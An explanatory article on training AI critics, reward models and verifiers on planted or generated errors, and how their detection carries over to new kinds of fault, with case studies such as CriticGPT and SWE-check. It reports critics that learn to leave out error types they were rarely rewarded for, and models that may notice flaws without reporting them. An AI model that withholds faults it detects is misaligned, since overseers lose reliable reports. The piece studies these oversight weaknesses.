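# Training AI critics and graders on examples of failure, and how well they detect new kinds of error

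## What are AI critics and graders, and what can failures teach them?

An AI grader is a model that judges work, usually the output of another model. It may score a chatbot's reply, mark a proof as right or wrong, or list the bugs in a program. A grader that writes out the faults it finds is called a critic. The grader and the model it judges are usually large language models, which first learn to predict text from enormous amounts of writing and are then trained further for particular jobs. Developers build graders because models produce far more than people can read, and some of that output is too long or technical for a hired reviewer to check with confidence.

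Training a critic requires examples of faults, each with some indication of what is wrong. Developers can plant faults in good answers, generate them with a program, or collect the mistakes that models make in ordinary work. Whichever method they choose, the faults in the training examples never quite match those the critic will meet later. The practical question is how much this mismatch reduces the critic's ability to detect errors.

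### Scores, verdicts and written critiques

The simplest output is a single score, which a reward model gives after reading a prompt and an answer. It usually learns to score from people's choices between pairs of answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard method. If the model gives two answers the scores r₁ and r₂, the probability that a person prefers the first is taken to be 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)). Training then adjusts the model so that it assigns high probability to the choices people made. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every score would leave the probabilities unchanged. A score of 3 therefore has no fixed meaning, and this kind of reward model can rank two answers correctly without indicating that both are bad.

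A verifier decides whether an answer is correct. Researchers call it an outcome reward model if it learns only from final results. Its training labels ignore the reasoning, so a solution that reaches the right number through two mistakes that cancel out counts as correct. A process reward model scores each step, so a person or an automated method has to mark every step of the training solutions as correct or incorrect (some schemes add "neutral"). *ScalePRM* (2025) trains graders in several formats on the same kind of input, a problem with a worked solution. One format gives only a yes or no on the final answer. Another marks each step before the final verdict, and a longer version adds a written reason before each mark.

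A critic's output is prose. In one published example, a model described the setting of a story as a medieval kingdom, although the story takes place inside the game Minecraft, and the critique reads: "The answer should mention that the setting is a video game." The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists as an advantage of written judgements that readers can see the grounds for each one. Lambert observes that language models acting as judges tend to score below ordinary reward models on tests built for reward models. Readable reasons help a person check the grader, but they don't make its judgements correct.

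### What developers use graders for

Critics can help human reviewers, who discard the bad complaints and reread passages they had skimmed. The model that wrote the answer can also use a critique to revise it. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) tests this with weak models criticising a stronger one's work, and reports that reliable improvement depends on the quality of the critiques.

Graders also choose among answers. In best-of-N selection, a model writes N answers to the same question and the developer keeps the one the grader scores highest. This can help even if the grader isn't very good. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) uses graders that are merely better than chance, some of which return scores while others return a yes or no.

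The most demanding use is to supply the reward in training. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a number (the reward), and changes so that actions with high rewards become more likely. Lambert's example is a thermostat that earns a point whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F. It starts by switching the heater on and off at random, and after many rounds it learns to turn the heater on when the room is cold.

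Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a language model using scores from a model of human preferences. Developers first train the language model to follow requests. They then collect people's preferences between answers and fit a reward model to them. Finally, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

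Some tasks need no learned grader, because a program can compare a mathematical answer with the known solution or run code against tests. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that creative writing, open-ended questions and long tasks that use tools mostly lack such checks. Developers use learned graders for these tasks, but the scores are only a proxy for what the developer wants.

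A grader's mistakes matter differently in each of these uses. A human reviewer can discard a baseless complaint. Best-of-N selection only requires the grader to rank answers to one question sensibly. But training pushes a model towards whatever the grader scores highly, including answers it scores highly by mistake.

### Spotting a bad answer and saying what is wrong with it

Trained critique models go back to *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022). The OpenAI team worked mainly on summaries of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. Contractors wrote summaries to train a model, then criticised that model's summaries, and a new model learned to write both summaries and critiques. The training data for this task came to about 15,000 critiques, 31,000 labels on whether an answer had any fault at all, and 42,000 judgements on whether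 a critique written by the model was valid and helpful. The critic learned by imitating what people had written, without reinforcement learning.

To test whether the critiques were useful, the team asked labellers to find as many faults as they could in a summary, with or without up to eight model-written critiques on the screen. Labellers with this help found about 50% more faults. That alone proves little, because people shown a list of critiques may accept bad ones. So the team also had contractors write misleading summaries, each with a hard-to-spot flaw that the contractor recorded. Labellers found the recorded flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without it. The share of their critiques that the summary's author accepted as valid hardly changed, at 71% against 73%. This second result is more convincing, and the team could measure it only because the contractors had planted the flaws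 and recorded them.

The same team asked whether a model that can classify an answer as flawed can also name the flaw. They took pairs of summaries written by one model and picked the better of each pair by two methods:

- The model gave each summary a probability of containing a flaw, and the summary with the lower probability won.
- The model wrote a critique of each summary, a person judged how valid and how severe the critiques were, and the summary with the milder critique won.

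The model's probabilities picked better summaries than its critiques did, so the model seems to have information that its critiques leave out. The gap was about the same for smaller and larger models. The probabilities also did better on a logic puzzle, but the critiques did better on six-digit addition and a reading-comprehension test.

The gap has more than one possible explanation. The model may register real flaws and fail to report them, which would be a problem for anyone relying on its reports. Saunders and colleagues also raise the possibility that the classifier recognises a careless writer's style and guesses from that, in which case there is no particular flaw to report. They suspect that the reversed results come from their method, because it checked the critiques against the truth before counting them but did not check the probabilities.

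Two later papers report the opposite gap, with critiques doing better than verdicts. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained classifiers alongside their code critic, CriticGPT. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the bug about 54% of the time. *Critique-RL* (2025) reports that when a critic is rewarded only for critiques that lead to correct revisions, its critiques become more helpful, but its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones lags behind.

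A good verdict is thus poor evidence of a good explanation, and vice versa. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) addresses this for graders in general by rewarding them for their reasons as well as their final choices.

### Why ordinary answers teach fault-finding poorly

The cheapest training examples would be the answers that models produce every day, with reviewers' comments attached. One problem is that many of those answers have no serious faults. In the summarisation work, labellers judged fewer than 15% of the weakest models' outputs to be free of faults, compared with over 30% of the best models' outputs. The better the model, the more answers a developer has to pay people to read for each fault they find. McAleese and colleagues give the same reason for not relying on unaltered answers.

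A label of "no fault found" is also unreliable. Saunders and colleagues report that labellers found something to criticise in 54% of the model's summaries when working alone, and in 78% with a critic's help. They concede that some of the extra criticisms were petty. But deliberately misleading summaries, whose faults were recorded, show that people working alone miss real faults, and a critic trained on their labels learns to miss the same ones.

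When two labellers compared the same two critiques, they agreed about 75% of the time, where chance would give 50%. They agreed no more often than when they compared the answers themselves. By this measure, judging a criticism was no easier than judging the work, although much of the case for critics assumes that it is. McAleese and colleagues also saw low agreement on critiques of ordinary code answers. It is hard to confirm an obscure claim or notice an important omission. Agreement improved when raters had a description of a specific bug and could check whether each critique had caught it.

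A known failure provides an answer key, and what it teaches depends on the type of grader. A reward model gets a pair of answers in which one is certainly worse. A process reward model gets the place where the solution goes wrong. A critic gets either a description of the failure to imitate or a fact that someone can use to check the critic's own description.

A grader also needs examples of correct answers, because one trained only on faulty answers doesn't learn when to report no fault. Saunders and colleagues trained models to judge whether an answer is faulty, and for their arithmetic and logic tasks they made exactly half of the example answers faulty. *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (2026) similarly starts with a balanced set of 2,000 examples to train a small critic that detects one kind of mistake, misreferring to data in a table. Balance stops a grader from doing well by always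 giving the more common verdict. It also makes faults far more common in training than they may be in use, which matters later for precision.

### Four things a test can change

Suppose a program takes correct sums of six-digit numbers and introduces an error into each by dropping one carry, and a critic learns to find these errors. People might base the claim that the critic "generalises" on very different tests.

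A critic can be tested on *fresh examples of a known error type*, such as new sums with errors inserted by the same program that produced its training errors. Success rules out little beyond memorisation of the training set.

Errors can come from a *new source*. The sums still have missing carries, but now a language model dropped them by mistake while adding. The program dropped one carry per sum, spread evenly across the columns, while the model might drop several in one sum, mostly in long runs of nines. A critic that stops after finding one error misses nothing in the program's sums but many errors in the model's.

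The dropped carry can appear in a new subject, such as a timetable, where minutes carry over at sixty instead of ten. It is the same kind of mistake, but recognising it takes knowledge that six-digit sums did not require.

*A new error type.* The addition is flawless, but the solver copied a digit wrongly from the question.

Success on one of these does not show that a critic will succeed on the next, because different critics can get the same score. For example, one critic might redo each sum from the question, while another looks for columns that are one short. Both would score the same in training and on fresh examples, so the developer could not tell from those scores which critic they had. Only the first would catch the miscopied digit, because that error does not leave a column one short.

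Evaluations with real errors tend to change several of these things at once, because natural bugs come from a new source and also include types that nobody planted. Researchers have measured lower recall on natural errors than on planted ones, but identifying the cause of that drop requires sorting the errors by type and counting each type separately.

### Recall when the mix of errors changes

Recall is the share of real errors that the grader catches. When errors come in several types, the overall figure is a weighted average:

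overall recall = sum over types of (share of type × recall on type)

The figures in this table are invented.

| Error type | Share in training | Share in use | Recall on the type |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 30% | 95% |
| B | 20% | 30% | 70% |
| C (absent from training) | 0% | 40% | 25% |

When errors are mixed as in training, the critic's recall is 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.90. In use, the critic is the same but the mix of errors is different, and recall falls to 0.30 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.70 + 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.595.

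The fall had two causes. If types A and B had become equally common and type C had never appeared, recall would have been 82.5%, so the change in the mix of familiar types accounts for 7.5 points. Type C accounts for the remaining 23 points. A developer who knows the new mix can fix the first problem by training on more examples of type B, but that does little for the second unless getting better at detecting B also helps with detecting C.

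The calculation also assumes that recall on type A stays at 95% when the errors come from a new source. If natural errors of type A are harder to spot and the critic catches 80% of them, the total drops again, to 55%.

The row for type C is the hard one to fill in, because nobody can list in advance the errors they have not thought of. The nearest substitute is a held-out type, which the developer knows about but keeps out of training and uses for testing. Even then, the count leaves out errors that both the reviewers and the critic miss, so measured recall will usually be too high.

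### Precision when faults are rare

Precision is the share of reported errors that are real. It depends on recall, on the false-alarm rate (the share of sound items that the grader wrongly flags), and on how common faults are to begin with, which statisticians call the base rate:

precision = (base rate × recall) / (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate)

Suppose a grader with 90% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate (again, invented figures) checks 2,000 items. If one item in 20 is faulty, the grader catches 90 of the 100 faulty items and wrongly flags 95 of the 1,900 sound ones. Of its 185 alarms, 90 are real, so its precision is about 49%.

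If only one item in 2,000 is faulty, the grader will probably catch it but will also raise about 100 false alarms, so precision falls below 1%. For half of the alarms to be real at that base rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from one sound item in 20 to about one in 2,200. On a balanced test set, the same grader would have a precision of about 95%.

Results from a balanced test, with equal numbers of correct and faulty answers, are therefore a poor guide to how many of a critic's alarms will be false in practice. A 5% false-alarm rate is a minor nuisance when someone is checking a few dozen answers that are often wrong, but it can make the critic useless when they are searching a large archive for a rare and serious fault. People stop reading the alarms after the first fifty turn out to be false. Best-of-N selection is less affected because it compares answers to the same question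 and needs no fixed threshold for raising an alarm.

Pushing a critic to find more faults also produces more false alarms. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims are more likely to catch a bug, but that longer critiques also contain more petty or imaginary problems. Suppose a longer critique raises recall from 90% to 95% and the false-alarm rate from 5% to 10%. If one item in 20 is faulty, precision drops from 49% to 33%, and the reviewer reads two false alarms for every real fault.

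## How do people plant errors for a critic to find?

Developers can pay people to create known errors. OpenAI did this for CriticGPT, a code critic built on GPT-4 and presented in June 2024. CriticGPT is now dated, and it reviewed only short pieces of code. But McAleese and colleagues tested it on both natural and planted bugs, and they published its failures along with its successes.

### Planting a bug

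The contractors came from the pool that OpenAI used for training ChatGPT, and they reported a median of five years' experience with Python. Each task began with a question from ChatGPT's training data and the answer ChatGPT had given. The team kept answers in which at least half the lines were Python, took the largest block of code and discarded the surrounding text. The contractor then worked through four steps:

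1. Edit the code to introduce a subtle bug.
2. Describe the bug as if they had found it while reviewing someone else's code.
3. Check that a current critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts, and if it doesn't, plant a trickier one.
4. Rank four critiques of the altered code, three by models and one made from the contractor's own description.

In the paper's example, a user asks for a Python function that makes a list of n lists. ChatGPT's code creates a new empty list n times. The contractor replaces this with a shorter expression that creates one empty list and repeats it n times. The results of both versions look identical when printed. But if someone uses the contractor's version to make three lists and adds 7 to the first, all three will contain a 7 because they are the same list. The critic in the example flags the function's name as not very descriptive but misses the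 bug, so the contractor can submit the bug.

OpenAI did not strictly enforce the one-in-three rule, but the check still made the bugs noticeably harder for both the critics and the research team to find. The team twice replaced the critic used for checking during the project, so contractors wrote many of the bugs to get past ChatGPT and many others to get past an early CriticGPT. Updating the checking critic keeps the training examples difficult as the critic improves, but it doesn't make them more varied, because a contractor whose bug is too easy can plant a subtler bug of the same type.

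### What the known bug adds to the rankings

Contractors rated each critique without knowing who or what had written it. They scored it from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether it named the planted bug, whether it missed any other severe problem, and whether it contained a petty or invented complaint. They also gave an overall rating. A reward model learned to predict the overall rankings, and reinforcement learning then trained the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

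Raters agreed more often than they did on ordinary code answers because they knew which bug to look for. In the list-of-lists example, they only had to look for a comment about the shared list. They agreed most on whether a critique had caught the reference bug, and less on whether it was comprehensive, petty or partly invented. Planting bugs therefore gives better information about missed bugs than about false alarms, because knowing about one bug doesn't help a rater decide whether a complaint about some other line is true.

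Contractors also ranked critiques of unaltered code. McAleese and colleagues say the large majority of their training data came from altered code, but their table of text lengths implies a more even split. Dividing each group's total length by its average length gives about 7,300 altered answers and 5,700 unaltered ones.

The team then trained critics on the unaltered code alone. As expected, these critics did much worse on planted bugs. More surprisingly, they also did much worse on natural bugs, even though their training code was closer to the natural test than the altered code was. The researchers suspect that raters' disagreements about unaltered code produced a poor reward model, which would mean that reliable labels mattered more than realistic errors.

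I would not put too much weight on this comparison. GPT-4 scored it, using the questions that people had answered in the other evaluations, and the team did not follow up with human ratings. Leaving out the altered code also removed more than half of the answers, by the count above, so some of the damage could have come from having less data. The paper describes no run that replaced the removed answers with an equal number of unaltered ones.

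### Searching for a longer critique

CriticGPT critiques code by quoting passages and commenting on each one. After reinforcement learning, it tended to write short critiques with few false complaints. The researchers added a search procedure, Force Sampling Beam Search, to make it look for more errors.

The procedure begins a quotation on the critic's behalf, so that the critic has to choose a passage and comment on it. It samples four such continuations and keeps the two that the reward model scores highest. It then removes the point where each critique ended, begins another quotation and samples four continuations of each. After four rounds there are 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 candidate critiques. The procedure selects the one with the highest value of

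reward-model score + length bonus × number of quoted passages

In a made-up example, one critique has a score of 2.0 and two passages, while another has a score of 1.5 and four passages. With a length bonus of 0.1 per passage, the shorter critique scores higher, at 2.2 to 1.9. With a bonus of 0.5, the longer one scores higher, at 3.5 to 3.0. The developer can therefore adjust the trade-off between missed bugs and invented ones by changing the bonus, without retraining the critic.

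The team tried four settings, which averaged two to five passages, and used the one that averaged four as its standard version of CriticGPT. Applying the same search to ChatGPT made its critiques more comprehensive but did not make them very precise. The researchers don't know which setting is best for training a model, because finding out would require collecting data and training separately at each one, which they considered too expensive.

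### Results on planted and natural bugs

The planted test set consisted of altered programs that the team had kept out of training. For the natural set, the team took answers that an earlier rater had marked down, citing a clear problem. ChatGPT had made these bugs itself, but a person had already found each one. They were easier to spot than the planted bugs and less severe on average.

| Test set | Comparison | How often raters preferred the first |
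|---|---|---|
| Planted bugs | CriticGPT against a human reviewer | More than 80% |
| Natural bugs | CriticGPT against a human reviewer | 62.8% |
| Natural bugs | Human with CriticGPT against a human alone | 60.4% |
| Natural bugs | CriticGPT against ChatGPT | 62.7% |

Two of these figures round to 63%, so they are easy to confuse. The paper's summary gives the preference over human critiques, while OpenAI's announcement for a wider audience, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), gives the preference over ChatGPT.

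CriticGPT and ChatGPT both caught far more planted bugs than human reviewers, although the humans spent a median of about fifty minutes on each example. McAleese and colleagues attributed this first to the humans' shorter reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge of particular libraries, and finally to the difficulty of the bugs. They also estimated that matching CriticGPT on planted bugs by increasing model size alone would take about thirty times as much pre-training compute.

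CriticGPT's advantage may have been smaller on natural bugs because it was worse at finding them, or because the human reviewers were better, since these bugs were easier for people. A preference rate can't distinguish between these explanations, and it reflects style and usefulness as well as accuracy.

CriticGPT invented problems and raised petty complaints much more often than the human reviewers, though substantially less often than ChatGPT. People working with CriticGPT did so at a rate between those of CriticGPT and people working alone. The researchers describe the remaining level as "still quite high". Contractors given a critique from the model often deleted comments and rarely added their own, which fits the finding that the teams made fewer false complaints than the model alone but their critiques were no more comprehensive.

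### The error types that CriticGPT learned to omit

For most of the project, the team mainly measured how often a critique named the planted bug. An appendix compares this with the share of critiques of natural bugs that raters judged comprehensive. Compared with ChatGPT, the version of CriticGPT without the search did better on planted bugs than on natural ones. The team explains that it "learns to omit many types of error that were rarer" among the planted bugs.

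This matters more for the use of planted errors than any of the preference rates do, because training made the critic stop reporting errors of the neglected types that it might otherwise have mentioned.

The rankings plausibly explain this. Suppose contractors often plant mistakes in loops but hardly ever plant calls to outdated libraries. A critic's comment about an outdated library will then seldom match the planted bug, so it will seldom get credit for catching one. A rater who can't confirm the comment may also mark it as trivial or made up. Over many rounds of training, the critic's safest policy is to leave such comments out. Testing it on more planted bugs will barely show the loss, because calls to outdated libraries are just as rare there.

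The same critic also made fewer claims in general, which probably left some natural bugs unreported. McAleese and colleagues report that it could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT on natural bugs, and they attribute this to its emphasis on precision and to the smaller amount of computation they used for it. The appendix doesn't list the omitted types or give the recall on each, so the size of each of the two effects is unknown.

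The search helped on both test sets. This suggests that the critic could still find some of the bugs it had been leaving out, and that training had changed what it reported more than what it could detect. But the researchers did not sort the recovered bugs by type, so the extra comments may mostly be about familiar errors.

The team also trained a version of ChatGPT with less data and computation, for a closer comparison with CriticGPT. Even without the search, CriticGPT had higher precision and recall than this version on natural bugs. Training on planted bugs therefore helped the critic find natural ones, though it also led the critic to neglect types that contractors seldom planted.

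### Answers that a first rater had called flawless

Another experiment tested CriticGPT well outside its training data. The team ran the version without the search on many answers from ChatGPT's training data that a first rater had called "flawless", most of which were not code. Whenever the critic reported a problem, a contractor reread the answer with the critique. In 24% of those cases, the contractor decided the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When second raters judged "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time.

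The 24% applies only to answers that the critic had flagged. Suppose it flagged 1,000 answers out of 10,000 (an invented number, since the paper doesn't give the share). Contractors would confirm serious problems in 240 of them, or 2.4% of all the answers. A second person rereading all 10,000 without help would give about 600 poor ratings. Reviewers using the critic would find more bad answers per hour, but most of the bad answers could still go unflagged.

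The comparison also changes two things at once. The critic chose which answers to send back, and the contractors had its complaints in front of them as they read. Some may have accepted complaints they would not have made themselves. Saunders and colleagues could check for this in their summarisation work because some of the flaws were on record, but this comparison had no planted flaws to check against.

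Even so, the result is good evidence that training on buggy code helped the critic find real faults in other kinds of answer. It doesn't conflict with the appendix on omitted errors, because errors that the critic failed to report never reached a contractor and so could not affect the 24%. McAleese and colleagues also found that contractors confirmed more problems, and saw fewer invented ones, when they started with the critiques that the reward model scored highest.

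### Competition code and the search for giveaways

Most of these experiments are based on the assumption that people make better judgements when they see more faults. The researchers tested this directly with competitive programming problems, where a set of tests shows whether a solution works. They gave contractors one passing and one failing solution to the same problem, with a critique of each. The contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct solution and could not run the code.

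The critiques did not help significantly. The team had to sample ChatGPT many times to find correct solutions to problems this hard, while the critic got only one attempt at each critique. The researchers suspect this imbalance was the cause. They used an early critic without the search and did not study whether giving the critic more computation would have changed the result. The result is still a useful warning because this was the only test in which the right answer didn't depend on a rater's opinion.

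The team also tested whether planted bugs had an obvious giveaway, such as clumsy editing. They trained classifiers on pairs of good and bad code to predict whether someone had tampered with a program. Small models did poorly and accuracy rose smoothly with size, which makes a crude giveaway unlikely. A subtle one is still possible, because a larger model could do better by understanding the bugs or by recognising the habits of the people who planted them. The critics were not simply relying on the signs the largest classifier used, since they still caught about half of the bugs in the cases that classifier got most confidently wrong.

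Planted bugs also differ from natural ones in ways that no classifier test would remove. A contractor edits a short program and describes a fault at a particular place. OpenAI acknowledges that real mistakes can be spread across many parts of an answer, and that its work focused on errors a reviewer can point to in one place. The paper suggests training models to insert the bugs instead, since these might look more like a model's own mistakes.

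### What later code reviewers learn from

Developers who have since described their training data in detail have relied more on real code and reviews. In January 2025, ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, described one such system in *BitsAI-CR* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2025). The team started with 120,000 comments from the company's code reviews, some by people and some by static analysis tools, which check code against fixed rules without running it. A language model removed chatter, expanded terse remarks into full explanations, and kept the comments that matched a list of review rules, which grew to 219.

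The researchers compared two critics with the same amount of training data. One learned from a random sample of human reviews and the other from data built around the list of rules. The second had higher precision (57.03% against 16.83%) and higher recall (45.50% against 31.55%), so organising the examples by error type helped on this test. But the test cases came from the same list of rules, so the comparison is little evidence of how well the critic finds bugs that the list doesn't cover. The scores also depend on a language model's judgement of whether each comment was correct.

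Sun and colleagues could not eliminate the critic's false claims through training, even with better examples and reinforcement learning. In one case, the critic generated a comment telling a developer to remove an underscore from a name that had none. They added a second model to check each comment before a developer saw it, which raised precision to 65.59% and lowered recall to 39.77%. Most of that model's training data came from live comments that staff had sampled and marked as right or wrong.

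ByteDance also tracked how often developers changed the lines a comment had flagged. When a rule's comments were accurate but developers kept ignoring them, the team considered dropping the rule. Here people chose what to omit and could see which rules had gone, whereas CriticGPT had learned its omissions as a by-product of training. But developers may ignore an important warning because it is inconvenient or hard to understand.

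SWE-check, a bug detector that the coding company Cognition built with the training company Applied Compute, learns from bugs that programmers introduced by accident. Feng, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing SWE-Check*, traced later fixes back to the changes that had caused the bugs. The critic sees the code as it stood after the faulty change and tries to find the bug. The later fix serves as the answer key, as a contractor's description did for CriticGPT. The team took the examples from public code and selected them to cover varied bug types and programming languages, according to Applied Compute's *Unlocking Real-Time Bug Detection at Cognition* (2026).

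The reward depends on both precision and recall. On code with no known bug, the critic gets full marks for reporting nothing and zero for reporting anything. Early versions gave precision and recall equal importance in the overall measure, and they flagged so many harmless changes that the team shifted the balance towards precision. The reward for each example became

½ × precision + recall

This may not be a shift in the wrong direction, because the weights come from approximating the overall measure near the critic's starting point. They fit that measure if the critic's initial recall was only about 35% of its precision. In that case, recall had much more room to improve, so each additional point of it was worth more.

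Feng and colleagues compared SWE-check with Opus 4.6, a much larger general model from Anthropic, using F1, a score that combines precision and recall and is high only when both are. On fresh examples from the same data pipeline, training eliminated SWE-check's initial gap of 0.09. On bugs that Cognition's staff had collected from the company's own code, training only reduced the gap from 0.49 to 0.29. Training on real bugs did not guarantee equal success on real bugs from elsewhere. The two tests differ in the code, in how people found the bugs and possibly in the mix of bug types, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference led to the weaker result.

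OpenAI also moved on from CriticGPT and trained its GPT-5-Codex model specifically to review code, according to *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025). In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) write that CriticGPT was designed for simpler tasks and wasn't suitable for practical use. The new reviewer can search the whole codebase and run programs, so it can find faults that aren't visible in the changed lines. Trębacz and colleagues don't say how much of its training data, if any, consists of planted bugs.

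They do explain which comments they want it to make. The value of a comment is

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

In an invented example, missing a real bug would waste an hour, checking a comment takes ten minutes, and a false alarm does harm equal to another twenty minutes. A comment is then worth making only if it has at least a 37.5% chance of being correct. OpenAI therefore accepts somewhat lower recall in the reviewer that developers see. For the automated checks used in training its code-writing models, it instead tolerates more false alarms to catch more errors.

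Real use also provides a new source of labels. In a talk under the same title, Trębacz, who also worked on CriticGPT, said that even very experienced engineers struggled to judge review comments on code they didn't maintain. She had sometimes dismissed a comment on her own code and discovered an hour later that it was right. Her team therefore looks at whether developers change their code after a comment, and she says these reactions could also serve as a training signal. Bugbot, a reviewer made by the code editor company Cursor, instead turns developers' responses into written rules, which Cursor describes as additional instructions for later reviews.

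These reactions give no information about bugs the reviewer missed. Trębacz and colleagues tested recall on problems that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed. Their reviewer caught more of these in code written by people than in code written by Codex. This gap is a possible concern because the same underlying model writes and reviews the Codex code, although the two sets of bugs may also differ in difficulty.

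A broader test uses bugs that people found either before or after a change was merged into a project. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, gave current AI agents the original changes to review, without telling them that there was a bug. In its top five comments, the best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, named 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before the merge and 64.2% of those that had got past review. CriticGPT's natural test set contained only bugs that a rater had already caught, so its results may also overstate how well it would have done on bugs that raters missed.

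## How can errors be generated automatically?

A program can turn one correct answer into dozens of faulty ones with almost no effort and record where each fault is. Some developers write rules that alter correct work. Others use a logic program to corrupt one step of an argument and work out the consequences. A language model can also be asked for a plausible mistake.

### Rules that alter correct work

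The simplest generator applies a fixed edit to a working program or a correct solution. Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) used this in *SWE-smith* as one of several ways to put bugs into Python code. Their software parses a function into a tree of its parts and makes a random change, such as deleting a loop or swapping one operator for another. It outputs the altered code and a record of the edit, and the cost per attempt rounds to zero cents. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) applies the same idea to multiplication and Sudoku.

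A rule can also replace a whole procedure with a wrong one. *MalruleLib* (Chen, Liu and Sonkar, 2026) contains 101 programs, each of which reproduces a misconception that education researchers had documented in school pupils. One program simulates a pupil who borrows in subtraction but forgets to reduce the next column, and so calculates 408 − 384 as 124 instead of 24. The software writes out both the correct working and the pupil's, using numbers for which the misconception affects the answer. The same pupil would get 589 − 384 right, because it needs no borrowing. Chen and colleagues built the library for tutoring software, but a critic could learn from the same pairs.

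A random edit to a program doesn't always introduce an error. For example, if a loop counts up from zero by ones while the counter is less than ten, replacing "less than" with "not equal to" doesn't change what the code does. Software testers call this an equivalent mutant. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026) cites estimates that between 4% and 39% of random edits are harmless in this way. No general procedure can identify all of them, because whether two programs always behave alike is undecidable.

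Editing one step of a worked solution can also leave it inconsistent with later steps. Suppose a solution reads "12 × 3 = 36, and 36 + 5 = 41", and a rule changes the first result to 38 but leaves the 36 in the next step. A critic could find this error by comparing the two numbers, without checking any multiplication. A model that miscalculated 12 × 3 as 38 would probably carry the 38 forward and get 43, so there would be no mismatch to find.

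### Corrupting a step and recomputing the rest

Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, remove this mismatch with a symbolic prover, a program that works out whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Build a chain of reasoning from a pool of rule templates, using the prover to confirm every step.
2. Choose a step, number k, and corrupt it with an error type that suits the rule used there.
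3. Ask the prover whether the corrupted conclusion follows from what came before step k. If it does, discard the example.
4. Treat the corrupted conclusion as a fact and recompute all the later steps.
5. Translate both chains into ordinary language, with the same names and background story.

In an invented example, the ferry is closed and the question is whether a concert will start late. The corruption is at step 2.

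| Step | Rule | Correct chain | Corrupted chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Either the ferry or the bridge is open, but not both. | The bridge is open. | The bridge is open. |
| 2 | Either the bridge is open or the bus takes the coast road, but not both. | The bus does not take the coast road. | The bus takes the coast road. |
| 3 | Either the bus takes the coast road or it arrives by noon, but not both. | The bus arrives by noon. | The bus does not arrive by noon. |
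| 4 | Either the bus arrives by noon or the concert starts late, but not both. | The concert does not start late. | The concert starts late. |

Step 2 of the corrupted chain ignores the words "but not both". The open bridge rules out the coast road, so the prover cannot derive the corrupted conclusion, and the example passes the check in step 3 of the procedure. The later steps of the corrupted chain apply their rules correctly to a false premise. If the program had kept the original chain's step 3, consecutive lines would have contradicted each other about whether the bus takes the coast road.

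In this example, Chi and Wang's labelling would mark steps 2, 3 and 4 as wrong, although steps 3 and 4 each follow from the step before. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) consider the correctness of such steps ambiguous, and their test, *ProcessBench*, requires finding only the earliest error.

The prover's check does not suit four of the eleven error types, which make up 21.5% of the training examples. These errors concern the order or direction of the reasoning, and their conclusions may be true. For these types, the software checks whether the step breaks the required order or direction. In one published example, about a baker called Monkey Buns, the corrupted chain skips the step establishing that he makes animal-shaped pastries, uses that fact anyway, and still reaches the correct final conclusion, so a grader that looked only at the final answer would miss the error.

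One of these four types, repeating a valid step from earlier in the chain, looks risky to me as training data. It accounts for 5.9% of the examples. The labels mark the repetition as the first error and every later step as wrong. Models often restate an earlier result before using it, and a grader trained on these labels might penalise them for it.

### Results in logic and mathematics

Chi and Wang trained process reward models on 20,000 examples, starting from two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They tested the reward models with best-of-8 selection on seven sets of reasoning questions. The original model wrote eight solutions to each question, and the reward model chose the one whose lowest-scoring step had the highest score. The table gives the average score over the seven sets.

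| Who chooses among the eight | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| The original model, without this training | 0.528 | 0.567 |
| The best grader trained on other data | 0.575 | 0.610 |
| Chi and Wang's grader | 0.591 | 0.615 |

The improvement over the original models is clear, but the lead over the other graders is small, especially for Qwen. Chi and Wang also report that their grader beat majority voting, which picks the most common of the eight answers. For Qwen, voting averaged 0.540. For Llama, they give an average of 0.574, but the seven voting scores they list average 0.609, which would put voting ahead of the grader. On one set, voting scores higher than a perfect selector would, which is impossible, so the table probably contains a misprint and the Llama comparison with voting is unsettled.

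They then tested whether the Llama grader could find errors in mathematics, although its training examples were all logic stories. They used ProcessBench, for which Zheng and colleagues had collected 3,400 solutions by language models, to problems ranging from school arithmetic to olympiad questions. Experts had marked the earliest wrong step in each solution or confirmed that there was none. The score on this test, F1, is

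F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

Here a is the percentage of faulty solutions in which the grader names the right step, and b is the percentage of correct solutions that it accepts. A grader that accepts everything scores zero, because a is zero. (This differs from the F1 used for code reviewers earlier.)

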